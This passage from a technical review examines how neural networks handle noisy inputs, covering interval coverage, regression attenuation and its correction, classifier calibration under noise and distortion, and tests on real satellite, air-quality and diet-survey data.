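Martin and Elster plotted the coverage instead of tabulating it, so the later paper has no figures to compare directly with the 72% and 42%, but the pattern is the same. On all four curves, the errors-in-variables intervals covered the true outputs close to 95% of the time, and the plug-in intervals did so much less often. This difference could simply reflect wider intervals, which always raise coverage, because 95% is close to the maximum. But Martin and Elster repeated the count for intervals meant to contain all other percentages of cases between 0 and 100%, and the errors-in-variables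 network was closer to the target throughout.

They also fitted a Bayesian regression that already had the right type of formula for each curve and only had to estimate its coefficients. Its coverage was low too, so a badly fitted network is not the explanation. (The paper's appendix describes the regression's error bar as including the label noise. On the linear data, such an interval would be about four times as wide as the effect of the input noise and would contain practically every true output, so the plotted interval must leave the label noise out.)

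When Martin and Elster added the label variance to both networks' intervals, both contained close to 95% of the noisy labels, so the plug-in network was adequate for predicting the next label. Whether it is also adequate for the true output depends on the last two columns of the table. On the linear curve, a plug-in interval with the label variance would be about ±0.44, but ±0.2 is enough. On the sine curve, the label noise is negligible, so the total spread would be about right on average. But input noise moves the output by up to about 0.8 where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat. A constant spread would be too narrow for the steep stretches and too wide for the flat ones, so a plug-in network would need a variance output.

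A variance output helps only if the learned variance is correct. *DeepUQ* tests this by comparing the predicted aleatoric uncertainty with the known value. It covers deep ensembles and deep evidential regression. The latter needs only one run because a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. The experiments add noise to either the inputs or the outputs, at three levels, and use both single numbers and two-dimensional data. For input noise, the researchers first had to propagate the noise to the output to find the correct aleatoric uncertainty.

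The predicted uncertainty rose with the injected noise in every experiment, but in half of the deep ensemble experiments its size did not match the true value. Error bars that are always half the correct size would also grow with the noise, so a user who sees this growth may mistake it for evidence that the error bars are correct.

### Flattened predictions and their correction

Ting tested the centre of the interval, whereas the tests so far concern its width. The question was whether a neural network flattens a relationship as much as a straight-line fit does. The true function was y = 2x, and the 1,000 training examples had true inputs that ranged evenly from −5 to 5. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Ting plotted its predictions for new cases against the true outputs and measured the slope, which would be 1 without flattening.

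When the standard deviation of the true inputs was 0.3, 1 and 3 times that of the noise, the slopes were about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The attenuation formula gives 0.08, 0.50 and 0.90. The network behaved like a straight-line fit, even though it had more than 4,000 parameters and could have fitted almost any curve.

LatentNN, Ting's method that fits an estimate of the true input for each training example, brought the slope back to about 1 at every noise level tested, from 0.1 to 1 times the spread of the true inputs. The slope varied more between runs as the noise grew, with a standard deviation across eight random seeds of about 0.01 at the lowest noise level and 0.09 at the highest. The strength of the weight penalty mattered less, and with noise at half the spread, the slope stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 as the penalty varied a thousandfold.

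The correction was harder with a few inputs than with one or many. Ting next generated each input by multiplying one shared hidden signal by a factor between 0.2 and 0.4 and adding separate noise. The plug-in slopes in the table are calculated from the attenuation formula for such inputs, and Ting's plug-in networks gave results close to that formula.

| Number of inputs | Plug-in, noise equal to signal | LatentNN, noise equal to signal | Plug-in, noise half the signal | LatentNN, noise half the signal |
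|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

According to Ting, with three inputs the method has to estimate three unknown values per example, and the inputs don't overlap enough to determine them. With ten or more, the inputs constrain each other. Ting concludes that the correction works best when the noise is less than about half the spread of the true inputs.

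The corrected slope also makes forecasts from raw readings less accurate, an effect these tests do not measure. In the single-input test, the true outputs have a standard deviation of about 5.8. When the noise is as large as the spread of the inputs, a corrected network that has learned y = 2x exactly makes a typical error of 2 × 2.9 = 5.8 on raw readings, no better than predicting the average output for every case. The flattened plug-in network makes a typical error of 4.1. At half that noise, the typical error is 2.9 for the corrected network and 2.6 for the plug-in network.

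Ting's most realistic test was to estimate a star's metallicity, its content of elements heavier than helium, from the brightness of its light at several neighbouring wavelengths. Metallicity uses a logarithmic scale on which 0 is the Sun's value and −2 is a hundredth of it. Ting generated the spectra with an emulator, a network trained to imitate physical models of stars. Metallicities ranged from −2 to 0. Ting added noise of 1% to 10% to each brightness value and of 0.05 to each metallicity label.

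With 10 wavelengths, the plug-in network's slope was about 0.7 at 5% noise and 0.5 at 10% noise. LatentNN's slope stayed at 0.95 or above at every noise level with 10 or 30 wavelengths. With three wavelengths, it was about 0.8 at 5% noise and 0.5 at 10% noise, while the plug-in slope at 10% noise was about 0.2. If the training stars centre on a metallicity of −1, a network with a slope of 0.5 predicts −1.5 for a star at −2, and one with a slope of 0.2 predicts −1.2. An astronomer using the −1.5 prediction could assign the star to the wrong part of the galaxy.

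This is stronger evidence than the straight line, because the brightness at each wavelength responds to metallicity along a curve, and the inputs resemble those of a real survey. But it is still a favourable simulation. Every star had the same temperature and surface gravity. Real samples should be harder, because varying temperatures made attenuation worse in Ting's earlier linear fits. The noise was also independent at each wavelength, whereas Ting notes that errors in real spectra are often correlated, because astronomers subtract the sky's light and rescale each spectrum. The emulator had been trained only on metallicities down to −1.5, so the spectra of the most metal-poor test stars were extrapolations, though Ting argues that this matters little for a test of attenuation. LatentNN gives a prediction without an error bar, so none of these tests measures coverage.

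### When the assumed noise is wrong

LatentNN received the correct noise levels in these tests. Ting expects it to correct too little if the noise level is set too low and too much if it is set too high, but the paper does not report how large the effect is. *DnNP* measures the effect of incorrect noise levels on its own model, a neural process with a denoising network in front of it.

The model learned from 10,000 random smooth functions. For each new function, it received between 5 and 30 example points with noisy input positions and predicted the rest of the curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large for functions that change substantially over a distance of about 0.5. Training the model with assumed noise levels between half and twice the true value gave typical errors from 0.363 to 0.406, compared with 0.373 at the correct level, and negative log-likelihoods from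 about 0.47 to 0.54. These differences are no larger than those between training runs with different random seeds.

The scores suggest that the error bars were about the right size on average. A bell-curve forecast with a typical error of 0.373 and a constant, perfectly calibrated spread would score 0.43, not much better than the model's scores. But a good average score can hide intervals that are too wide or too narrow for some functions, and the paper does not report coverage. The result, like the noise level the model learned in the same kind of simulation, does not carry over easily to a single table of noisy readings.

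At five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, the denoising model also had a better negative log-likelihood than an ordinary neural process trained on the same noisy data. An ordinary neural process trained on exact inputs served as the reference for both. That comparison is convincing, but a second one in *DnNP* is not. In the second test, the models had to reconstruct a whole image of a handwritten digit from 100 pixels with noise added to their recorded positions.

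| Average shift of a pixel | Typical error, ordinary model | Typical error, denoising model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | Not tested |
| 0.02 pixels | 0.243 | 0.148 |
| 7.4 pixels | 0.239 | 0.143 |

The ordinary model's error was 72% higher with shifts of a fiftieth of a pixel than with exact positions, although shifts that small hardly change the image. The error then stayed almost the same when the noise became 500 times larger. Something other than the noise, such as a difference in training, probably made the ordinary model worse. The paper explains the flat errors by noting that they mostly reflect pixel brightness, but this does not explain the jump at the smallest shift. The denoising model's advantage here is therefore weak evidence that it handles input noise better.

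A network can also face noise that was absent from its training data. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, trained networks on real data and then added random noise to the inputs at test time. They knew the noise they added, but not the true function. For each noise level, they calculated a bound that the mean squared error stays below with 95% probability, and divided it by the error without added noise.

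Two of Levene and Harris's five datasets are regressions, each with only 31 points. One relates the US cancer death rate to the calendar year from 1990 to 2020. The other relates flu vaccination rates to each country's index number in a list of 31. A country's place in a list has no measurement error, so the second dataset has little relevance to measuring instruments. The datasets were too small to set any points aside for testing, so Levene and Harris tested both networks on the training points.

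For the cancer data, the bound reached twice the noise-free error when the added noise was about 5% of the spread of the years, or roughly half a year. This noise level is approximate because it comes from a smooth curve fitted to the results, and the curve starts at 1.25 times the noise-free error instead of 1. When the noise is as large as the spread of the years, the bound on this curve is about 94 times the noise-free error.

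Levene and Harris nevertheless rank this network as the most robust of the five, ahead of a heart-disease classifier whose error bound less than doubled at the same relative noise. They first rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the damage and leaves only how early and how steeply it sets in. The unscaled curves are more useful for judging how far to trust a prediction.

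They did not evaluate error bars, but their figures can be used to estimate how often an interval of fixed width would contain the label. If the width is set from the noise-free error and the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval would contain about 83% of labels once the mean squared error had doubled, and about 16% once it had grown 94-fold.

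## Tests of whether classifiers become less confident as inputs get noisier

Researchers usually still know the correct category of a test image after adding noise to it, so they can raise the noise step by step and check whether a classifier's confidence falls as far as its accuracy does.

A small example shows how an ordinary classifier can fail this check. A sensor's values average −1 in one of two equally common categories and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. A network trained on exact values picks the category by the sign of the value and outputs the correct probabilities. The table shows its results on noisy readings.

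| Input noise | Accuracy | Average confidence | Temperature that corrects the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 96.3% | 2 |
| 1 | 81.4% | 95.9% | 5 |

Noise of 0.2 hardly changes accuracy, so confidence should hardly change either. Noise of 1 lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points but confidence by only 2, because many readings land far on the wrong side of zero, where the network's confidence is high. Training on readings with that much noise would not improve accuracy, since the sign is still the best predictor, but it would lower average confidence to 81%, as would dividing the scores by a temperature of 5. A temperature fitted on exact values stays at 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

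### Corrupted photographs

The best-known test of this kind deliberately violates transportability by training on clean images and testing on distorted ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 with 10 categories and ImageNet with 1,000. They applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths each, and compared a plain network with temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks.

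Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on distorted images and the lowest calibration error on strongly distorted ones. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

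One test used a fully connected network with three hidden layers to predict whether people would click on an online advertisement. Its inputs were 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and Ovadia and colleagues replaced the categorical values with random ones at increasing rates. They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better. Ensembles scored best at most rates, but dropout did better when more than 60% of the values were random. Temperature scaling scored worse than no correction.

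The ranking was different on handwritten digits, which Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted sideways. Variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images but had by far the best Brier score under strong distortion. They found variational inference hard to get working on larger problems.

These results are about distortion in general, because the image benchmark mixes random noise with effects such as blur and the digit test contains no noise. Blur changes an image in the same way every time, so it resembles a systematic error more than the random input noise of an errors-in-variables model.

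### What newer networks changed

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three image networks from after 2019 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet, using both clean images and 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. The older networks' calibration error grew with the strength of the distortion, as in 2019. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error fell as the distortion grew stronger.

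A network's calibration can improve under distortion even if its confidence does not change. ConvNeXt was underconfident on clean images. It was right on 86.2% of them and had a calibration error of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77%. If distortion lowered its accuracy to 77% and left its confidence unchanged, the two would match. Hekler and colleagues similarly explain that distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence of the recent ones.

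Temperature scaling on clean images removes that margin. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it increased EVA's calibration error at the two highest strengths by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. The recent networks also lost their unusual behaviour when Hekler and colleagues retrained them to classify skin lesions from about 10,000 photographs. Calibration error then rose with classification error for every design. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge collections of similar images and not from the networks' design.

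Ensembles have kept their advantage in several recent comparisons. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) tested a vision transformer, a common recent type of image network, on distorted ImageNet photographs. Depending on the strength of the distortion, the calibration error was about 4% to 10% for a single network and about 1% to 2% for an ensemble. An ensemble of an older type of network had a calibration error above 16% on a different collection, CIFAR-100. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of efficient ensembles, full ensembles had the best average accuracy on distorted ImageNet photographs, but their accuracy fell from 73% at the lowest strength to 36% at the highest, and their Brier score doubled from 0.38 to 0.76.

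Results on noisy test images vary far more between datasets than between methods. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports the calibration error of ensembles trained only on clean images. For ensembles of convolutional networks, the error was about 52% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, but only 5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes. For ensembles of Bayesian networks, it was 39% and 8%. Testing an ensemble only on Fashion-MNIST would therefore not have revealed its large error on CIFAR-10.

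*Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, adding random noise in the later layers of a single network. This lowered the average calibration error over seven types of distortion from 0.105 to 0.056.

### Sensor noise in satellite images

The clearest figures for noise alone come from satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a single classification layer on its output, using clean images from four datasets with 10 to 45 categories. They then simulated the noise of a camera's detector:

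noisy value = Poisson(ηx)/η + σε.

Here x is the clean pixel value and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise variance is x/η + σ², where the first term models the random arrival of light and the second models the error in reading the detector. Brighter pixels therefore tend to have larger errors. Across the five severity levels, η decreased and σ increased.

The 16 encoders averaged 84% accuracy on clean images, 15% at severity 3 and 8% at severity 5, which is close to chance. The table shows the average calibration error of the two main groups of encoders.

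| Encoders trained on | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of this calibration error is overconfidence, so average confidence is roughly average accuracy plus average calibration error. By this estimate, confidence was between 80% and 88% on clean images and about 74% at severity 3. It was still about 75% at severity 5, although accuracy had fallen by almost half since severity 3. Confidence was lower on noisy images than on clean ones, but it fell much less than accuracy did.

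Results on clean images were also a poor guide to which encoder would do best at severity 3. Swin-Tiny had the highest calibration error on clean images, 0.064, but the lowest at severity 3, 0.25, while TerraMind's rose from 0.027 to 0.83. Accuracy rankings on clean images and at severity 3 were almost unrelated.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether a user could avoid errors by discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. On clean images this raised the accuracy of the remaining predictions. The gain shrank towards zero as the noise grew, and for three of the satellite encoders it became slightly negative. Lowering every confidence by the same rule can in principle correct a calibration error, but it doesn't help users find the wrong answers when the classifier is as confident in them as in the right ones.

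The satellite encoders may be overconfident because noise changes their internal representation of an image too little, so the last layer receives nearly the same input and produces nearly the same confidence. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, their representations of clean and distorted images scored about 0.82 on average, compared with 0.61 for encoders trained on photographs. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations changed little.

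Lehmann and colleagues tested corrections only on artificial clouds, where temperature scaling had almost no effect and ensembles helped some encoders and harmed others. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems, because the five members shared one frozen encoder and differed only in their last layer, so they all used the same image features. Ovadia and colleagues had trained every member separately.

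### Networks that receive the noise level as an input

All the networks so far had to infer the noise level from the image. Supplying it as a second input can help because the same reading can justify different levels of confidence depending on how noisy it is. In the sensor example, if half the readings are exact and half have noise of 1, a reading of 0.5 means a 98% chance of the upper category when it is exact and 69% when it is noisy. Without the noise level, a network can only output the average, 84%.

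Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tested whether networks learn this kind of adjustment. Each of their networks has one set of inputs for the values and another for their standard deviations. Separate first layers process the two sets, and later layers combine them. The tests cover three problems:

- Two Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half circles, with a small fully connected network
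- Fashion-MNIST, with a larger convolutional network
- a regression on a wavy curve, with a small fully connected network

The tests compared a plain network with ensembles of five networks, dropout, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units) and Flipout, a form of variational inference. The tests on Two Moons also included a method that measures how far an input lies from the centre of each category.

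Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich first trained on one noise level and then raised the stated noise at test time, up to 2.0 on Two Moons and from 0 to 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Ensembles and Flipout became clearly less confident. The other methods' confidence barely changed, and the plain network became badly miscalibrated on Two Moons. When they trained on several noise levels, up to five, most methods reacted very little to the stated noise. They conclude that most of these networks fail to model input uncertainty, and that ensembles model it best.

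Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's criticism that some methods are insensitive to the stated noise depends on whether that noise was related to the input values. According to the description of the set-up, the networks received the original, uncorrupted values. The second input, the stated noise, was a set of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, rather than σ itself, so it could be negative. These numbers carry no information about the category, so the correct response is to ignore them, and the methods criticized for insensitivity came closest to doing so.

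A simpler explanation for the fall in the ensembles' confidence is then that training left some of the random initial weights in place. If the second input varies by only about 0.2 in training, training does little to remove the initial weights on that input. When the input varies by about 2 at test time, those leftover weights have ten times the effect, and the members disagree because their leftover weights differ. Training on several noise levels provides more evidence that the input is useless, which would explain why the reaction mostly disappeared.

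Other passages of the paper suggest that the input values themselves were noisy. The conclusion describes adding Gaussian noise to the datasets, and the illustrations show noisy points and images. If the values were noisy, the networks whose confidence barely changed should have become less confident. Noise of 2.0 is twice the radius of the half circles in Two Moons, so accuracy would have fallen steeply, and unchanged confidence would have produced a large calibration error. But DropConnect's confidence barely changed, and its calibration error varied the least of any method on Two Moons. This fits uncorrupted values better, although even the smallest variation may not have been small.

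The paper's text and captions are also inconsistent about several results. The training noise level for Two Moons is 0.5 in the description of the set-up but 0.2 in the results. After training on several noise levels, the method that still reacted to the stated noise was Flipout according to the text and ensembles according to the caption. For the regression, the text describes dropout as insensitive and Flipout as sensitive, but one caption lists dropout among the most sensitive methods and another describes Flipout as barely sensitive. The descriptions agree only on how ensembles reacted after training on a single noise level.

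### When the noise level carries information

Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata (2021), in *The information of attribute uncertainties*, gave networks measurements that were actually noisy. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich later adapted the study's two-input design. The earlier study generated curves that bend either upwards or downwards and measured each at 20 points, with noise at each point that matched that point's own error bar. Small convolutional networks then had to classify which way each curve bent. Some received only the measurements, and others also received the error bars.

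In theory, using the error bars helps a lot because it lets a classifier give more weight to precise points. In the main test, the largest error bars were 11 times the smallest. Rodrigues and colleagues' formulas give a standard error for the estimated curvature of about 0.5 when the calculation uses the error bars and 1.0 when it ignores them. The true curvatures average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a classifier based on this estimate would be right about 96% of the time with the error bars and 83% without them.

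Networks given the error bars came close to the accuracy of a standard statistical fit that also used them. Networks without the error bars remained less accurate even with 500,000 training curves. As theory predicts, the error bars gave no advantage when the noise was equal at every point or when it was Poisson noise, whose size a network can work out from the measurement itself.

Rodrigues and colleagues also compared each network's confidence with the probability of the correct direction, which they calculated for each curve from its measurements and error bars. They first converted the confidence to the same scale with a fitted formula. When the noise was nearly equal everywhere, the typical difference was 5 to 8 percentage points for all the networks. When the noise varied widely, it was about 20 points for networks that weren't given the error bars and 8 or 9 for those that were. Without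 the error bars, a network's confidence does not show which curves have poor measurements.

The conversion was necessary because the networks were more confident than the calculation. Where the calculation gave 80%, the networks with error bars gave about 94%. The higher figure was probably correct, because the calculation treated all curvatures between −3 and 3 as equally likely, whereas the networks had learned from the training curves that curvatures cluster around −1 and +1. With a standard error of 0.5, an estimated curvature of 0.42 gives 80% if all curvatures are equally likely and 94% if they cluster this way.

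### Checking confidence against accuracy

A test that measures only whether confidence falls can favor the wrong network. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 2,000 images of handwritten digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and measured how often a noisy image received higher epistemic uncertainty than a clean one. A classifier scores 0.5 if its uncertainty does not separate noisy images from clean ones, and 1 if it is always higher for noisy images. The classifiers CDEC and CBDL scored 0.93 and 0.79.

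CDEC looks better by that measure, but its accuracy on the noisy images was 48%, while CBDL's was 90%. CDEC therefore needed to raise its uncertainty a great deal, and CBDL only a little. The score depends only on the order of the images, so it does not show whether CDEC raised its uncertainty enough. If a user rejected the half of the noisy images about which CBDL was most uncertain, about 81% of the rejected answers would be correct even if that half contained all of CBDL's mistakes.

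## Evidence from real instruments, surveys and medical tests

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the noise themselves. In real data, sensors drift, weather forecasts go wrong in the same way over a whole region, and people forget what they ate. Researchers can use real data to test a method under these errors, but the data rarely include the true input ζ, so they can usually count only how often an interval contains the recorded outcome. Some datasets contain a partial substitute for the true input, such as a second measurement of the same person or the result of a slower, more accurate test.

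### Ocean winds from satellite radar

*Neural network modelling with input uncertainty* (Cornford, Wright and colleagues, 2000) applied Wright's method, which treats the true inputs as unknowns, to a satellite radar. The radar sends microwaves to the sea and measures how much power comes back from ripples about 5 cm long. Wind makes the ripples, so the returned power depends on the wind's speed and direction. To estimate the wind from a radar reading, forecasters need a model that predicts the reading from the wind, which they can then invert.

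Training such a model requires radar readings paired with winds. Few instruments measure wind at sea, so the researchers used winds calculated by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecast wind is the observed input, and the real wind is the true input.

Ramage (1998), in *Neural Networks for Modelling Wind Vectors*, a thesis from the same project, estimated how much these errors in the forecast winds matter. The radar's own noise is about 0.2 decibels, or 5% of the returned power. Among readings with forecast wind speeds between 9 and 10 metres per second, Ramage found that errors in those speeds scattered the returned power by about 5 decibels, a factor of three. Networks trained in the usual way learned a smoothed relationship that lay consistently to one side of the radar readings. Ordinary test errors could not reveal this bias because they came mostly from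 the forecast winds. Ramage concluded that networks with similar test errors could be very different, and that stopping training when the validation error starts to rise was not a valid method here.

The radar data can also be used to check a model without knowing the true wind. The radar's three antennas view each patch of sea from different directions, so every patch gives three readings, which can be plotted as one point in three-dimensional space. Wind has only a speed and a direction, so for a given beam angle the points should lie close to a curved surface, which a good model has to reproduce.

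Ramage first tried to sample the true winds together with the weights. With 1,000 training examples there were 2,074 unknowns, and the sampler had not converged after tens of hours. In *A scatterometer neural network sensor model with input noise*, Cornford, Ramage and Nabney (1998) instead searched for the single most probable set of weights and true winds. Ting's LatentNN works in much the same way.

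*Improved Multi-beam Neural Network Scatterometer Forward Models* (Cornford, Nabney and Ramage, 2000) assumed an error of 1.5 metres per second in each of the wind's two components for the project's later networks. The table compares these networks with CMOD4, the formula forecasters used at the time. The wind figures come from about 50,000 test cases.

| Model | Average distance from readings to the surface (decibels) | Typical error in the wind (metres per second) | First answer within 20° of the forecast direction |
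|---|---|---|---|
| CMOD4 | 0.29 | 3.26 | 32% |
| One network for all antennas | 0.31 | 2.76 | 45% |
| Separate network for the middle antenna | 0.22 | 2.71 | 51% |

Cornford and colleagues credit their better wind estimates largely to their treatment of input noise. But earlier researchers had fitted CMOD4 with a very similar objective, so the table mainly compares flexible neural networks with a rigid function. Better evidence is their remark that the same networks gave very poor results when trained without allowing for input noise, although the paper gives no figures.

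The test winds were forecasts too, from the UK Meteorological Office. If their errors were also 1.5 metres per second in each component, and independent of the satellite's, they would contribute a typical error of 2.1 to every model's result. Removing that contribution would leave about 2.5 for CMOD4 and 1.7 for the best network, an improvement of 32% instead of the measured 17%. A noisy reference can therefore hide much of a real improvement. However, the scoring made every model's errors look smaller, because several winds usually fit the same radar readings and the researchers scored the one closest to the forecast.

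Ramage also found that data selection can create bias. The training set excluded cases with forecast winds below 4 metres per second because the radar works badly in light winds. Cases with lighter true winds remained only where the forecast had overestimated them. With a forecast error of 1.5 metres per second, a true wind of 2 is forecast above the cutoff 9% of the time, and those forecasts average 4.7. The usual errors-in-variables model assumes that errors average zero, which is no longer true of the remaining data. Discarding extreme readings to clean a dataset can have the same effect.

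These networks estimate the wind without giving an error bar. Their results are evidence that input noise can distort a learned function, but they do not show whether any uncertainty interval has the right width.

### Air-quality sensors and weather stations

*DnNP* includes the most recent test on real sensors, which does score error bars. The researchers collected hourly readings from 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, a Massachusetts town of about 18 square kilometres, between May 24 and September 19, 2024. Each model received readings from roughly 19 sensors for a given hour. It then predicted the logarithm of the concentration of PM2.5 (particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres) at other places from their location, temperature and humidity. The test covered the last 12 days and about 10 sensors that the researchers had kept out of training.

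A second test used daily sea-level pressure at 29 weather stations in California over the first 90 days of 2026, with the last nine days reserved for testing. In both tests, the researchers treated locations as exact and took the input noise from the manufacturers' specifications, which were ±0.2 °C and ±1.8% humidity in Brookline, and ±0.5 °C and ±2% humidity in California.

The table compares an ordinary neural process with one that has a denoising network in front. Each figure is an average over five random seeds. Always predicting the average would give a typical error of 0.776 for particles and 0.108 for pressure.

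| Target | Inputs besides location | Typical error, ordinary | Typical error, denoising | Negative log-likelihood, ordinary | Negative log-likelihood, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | Humidity | 0.457 | 0.320 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Particles | Temperature | 0.439 | 0.337 | 1.04 | 0.36 |
| Particles | Both | 0.430 | 0.348 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Pressure | Temperature | 0.052 | 0.036 | −1.24 | −1.24 |
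| Pressure | Humidity | 0.076 | 0.039 | −1.09 | −1.23 |
| Pressure | Both | 0.064 | 0.048 | −1.17 | −1.21 |

The denoising model had the smaller error in every row. In the first row the gap was 0.137, several times the variation between seeds (0.036 for the ordinary model and 0.023 for the denoising model). On negative log-likelihood, the two models tied for pressure with temperature. With both inputs they differed by 0.03, less than the denoising model's variation of 0.07 between seeds, so that row is also close to a tie.

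The paper's main results for particles are a 30% lower error and a 73% lower negative log-likelihood. The 73% has little meaning because the zero point of the negative log-likelihood depends on the scale of the target. Dividing every target value (the logarithm of the concentration) by 2 would subtract 0.69 from both scores in the first row and turn the 73% into almost 200%.

The scores can be used to check roughly whether the error bars were the right size. If a forecast has a constant spread of the right size, its negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of its typical error plus 1.42. The ordinary model in the first row had a typical error of 0.46, which would give a score of 0.64, but its actual score was 1.10. That gap is consistent with a stated standard deviation of about 0.26, and 95% intervals based on that figure would contain only about 74% of the recorded values. The denoising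 model's expected score was 0.28 and its actual score was 0.30, so its error bars were about the right size on average. These estimates are rough because they assume the same spread for every prediction and bell-shaped errors.

The same calculation for pressure explains the ties. The ordinary model's three scores all match a predicted standard deviation of 0.10, and the denoising model's all match about 0.11, whatever the inputs. These standard deviations are as large as the error from always predicting the average, so nearly every recorded pressure would fall inside either model's 95% interval. Neural process software often keeps the standard deviation from falling below 0.1, which would produce this pattern. When the standard deviation is stuck far too high, a smaller error hardly improves the score, so the California results are weak evidence of which model has better error bars.

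### Whether sensor noise explains the gain

A humidity error of ±1.8% could explain more of the 30% difference in error than its size suggests, because each prediction compares sensors within a single hour, and humidity varies less across a small town than over a summer. If humidity varied by only 2 percentage points between sensors, an error of 1.8 points would reduce the learned slope to 55% of its true value.

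Even so, humidity errors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.457 and 0.320. They would have to add a standard deviation of √(0.457² − 0.320²) = 0.33 to the ordinary model's predictions, and an error of 1.8 points could do this only if each point of humidity changed the output by 0.18. With natural logarithms, a difference of 10 points between two sensors would then mean a sixfold difference in particle concentration. The denoising network's corrections were also small relative to the assumed noise, as the researchers expected for sensors this accurate.

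The gain was also no larger when more inputs were noisy. For particles it was 30% with humidity, 23% with temperature and 19% with both.

Some other difference between the models may therefore be responsible. The denoising model draws a random input near each reading during training, which resembles noise injection and can prevent overfitting. It also has an extra network and an extra setting that the researchers tuned on validation data. A fair control would add the same random noise to the ordinary model's inputs, or give that model a network of the same size without a noise model. The real-data experiments compare the denoising model only with the ordinary neural process and with always predicting the average, so they can't separate the effect of the noise model from the effects of these other changes. The earlier handwritten-digit test also suggests another cause, because the ordinary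 model did much worse even when pixels moved by a fiftieth of their width.

The test values are also sensor readings. In Brookline, the same instruments measured the inputs and the particles, so humid air could cause errors in both. A model can then predict the reading well partly by predicting its error, as in the earlier example of a thermometer and a meter that share a power supply.

### Diet surveys and repeated measurements

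In nutrition research the errors are much larger. A common instrument is the 24-hour recall, in which people report everything they ate and drank the previous day. Researchers usually want a person's long-term average intake, and one day is a poor guide to it. Urine tests can approximate the true intake of sodium, potassium and protein, and a test with labelled water can approximate energy intake, but no test covers the whole diet.

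Spicker and colleagues combined simulations with real records from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a large US study. In their simulated diets, one component had a variance of 20 between people and 38 from day to day, on a transformed scale. The attenuation factor is then 20/(20 + 38) = 0.34 for a single recall, 0.51 for the average of two and 0.84 for the average of ten.

Their simulations fixed the total number of recalls and varied how many came from each person. With 60,000 or 120,000 recalls, having fewer people complete more recalls each gave better predictions. For example, 6,000 people with ten recalls each did better than 30,000 with two. This did not hold with only 12,000 recalls, because the networks needed more people to train reliably. The simulations also leave out fatigue, which makes people's answers worse over a long series of recalls. Spicker and colleagues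 still argue that the usual two recalls are too few for prediction.

Error also depended on how the researchers entered the recalls. Giving the network each day as a separate input, instead of averaging a person's days, produced the lowest error on the training data but the highest on new data. In these simulations the order of the days carries no information, so averaging discards little, while separate inputs give the network many more ways to fit the noise.

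Another simulation, of 40,000 people with two dietary recalls each, compared networks with linear regression on an outcome that depended nonlinearly on two dietary components. The network was much better in the more strongly nonlinear scenario when both methods received the true intakes, but this advantage disappeared when they received the recalls. This is probably because noise removes most of the curvature that a network could have used. Treated separately, a linear term keeps about 51% of its size after averaging two recalls, while a squared term keeps only about 26%.

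The real data gave a similar result. Spicker and colleagues predicted adults' diastolic blood pressure from reported sodium and potassium and from facts such as age and smoking. They trained on 8,442 people and tested on 2,112. The table gives typical errors in millimetres of mercury, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network, recalls averaged | 11.41 | 11.94 |
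| Network, recalls separate | 11.36 | 11.95 |
| Simple regression, recalls averaged | 11.78 | 12.12 |
| Regression with 44 selected terms | 11.50 | 11.92 |

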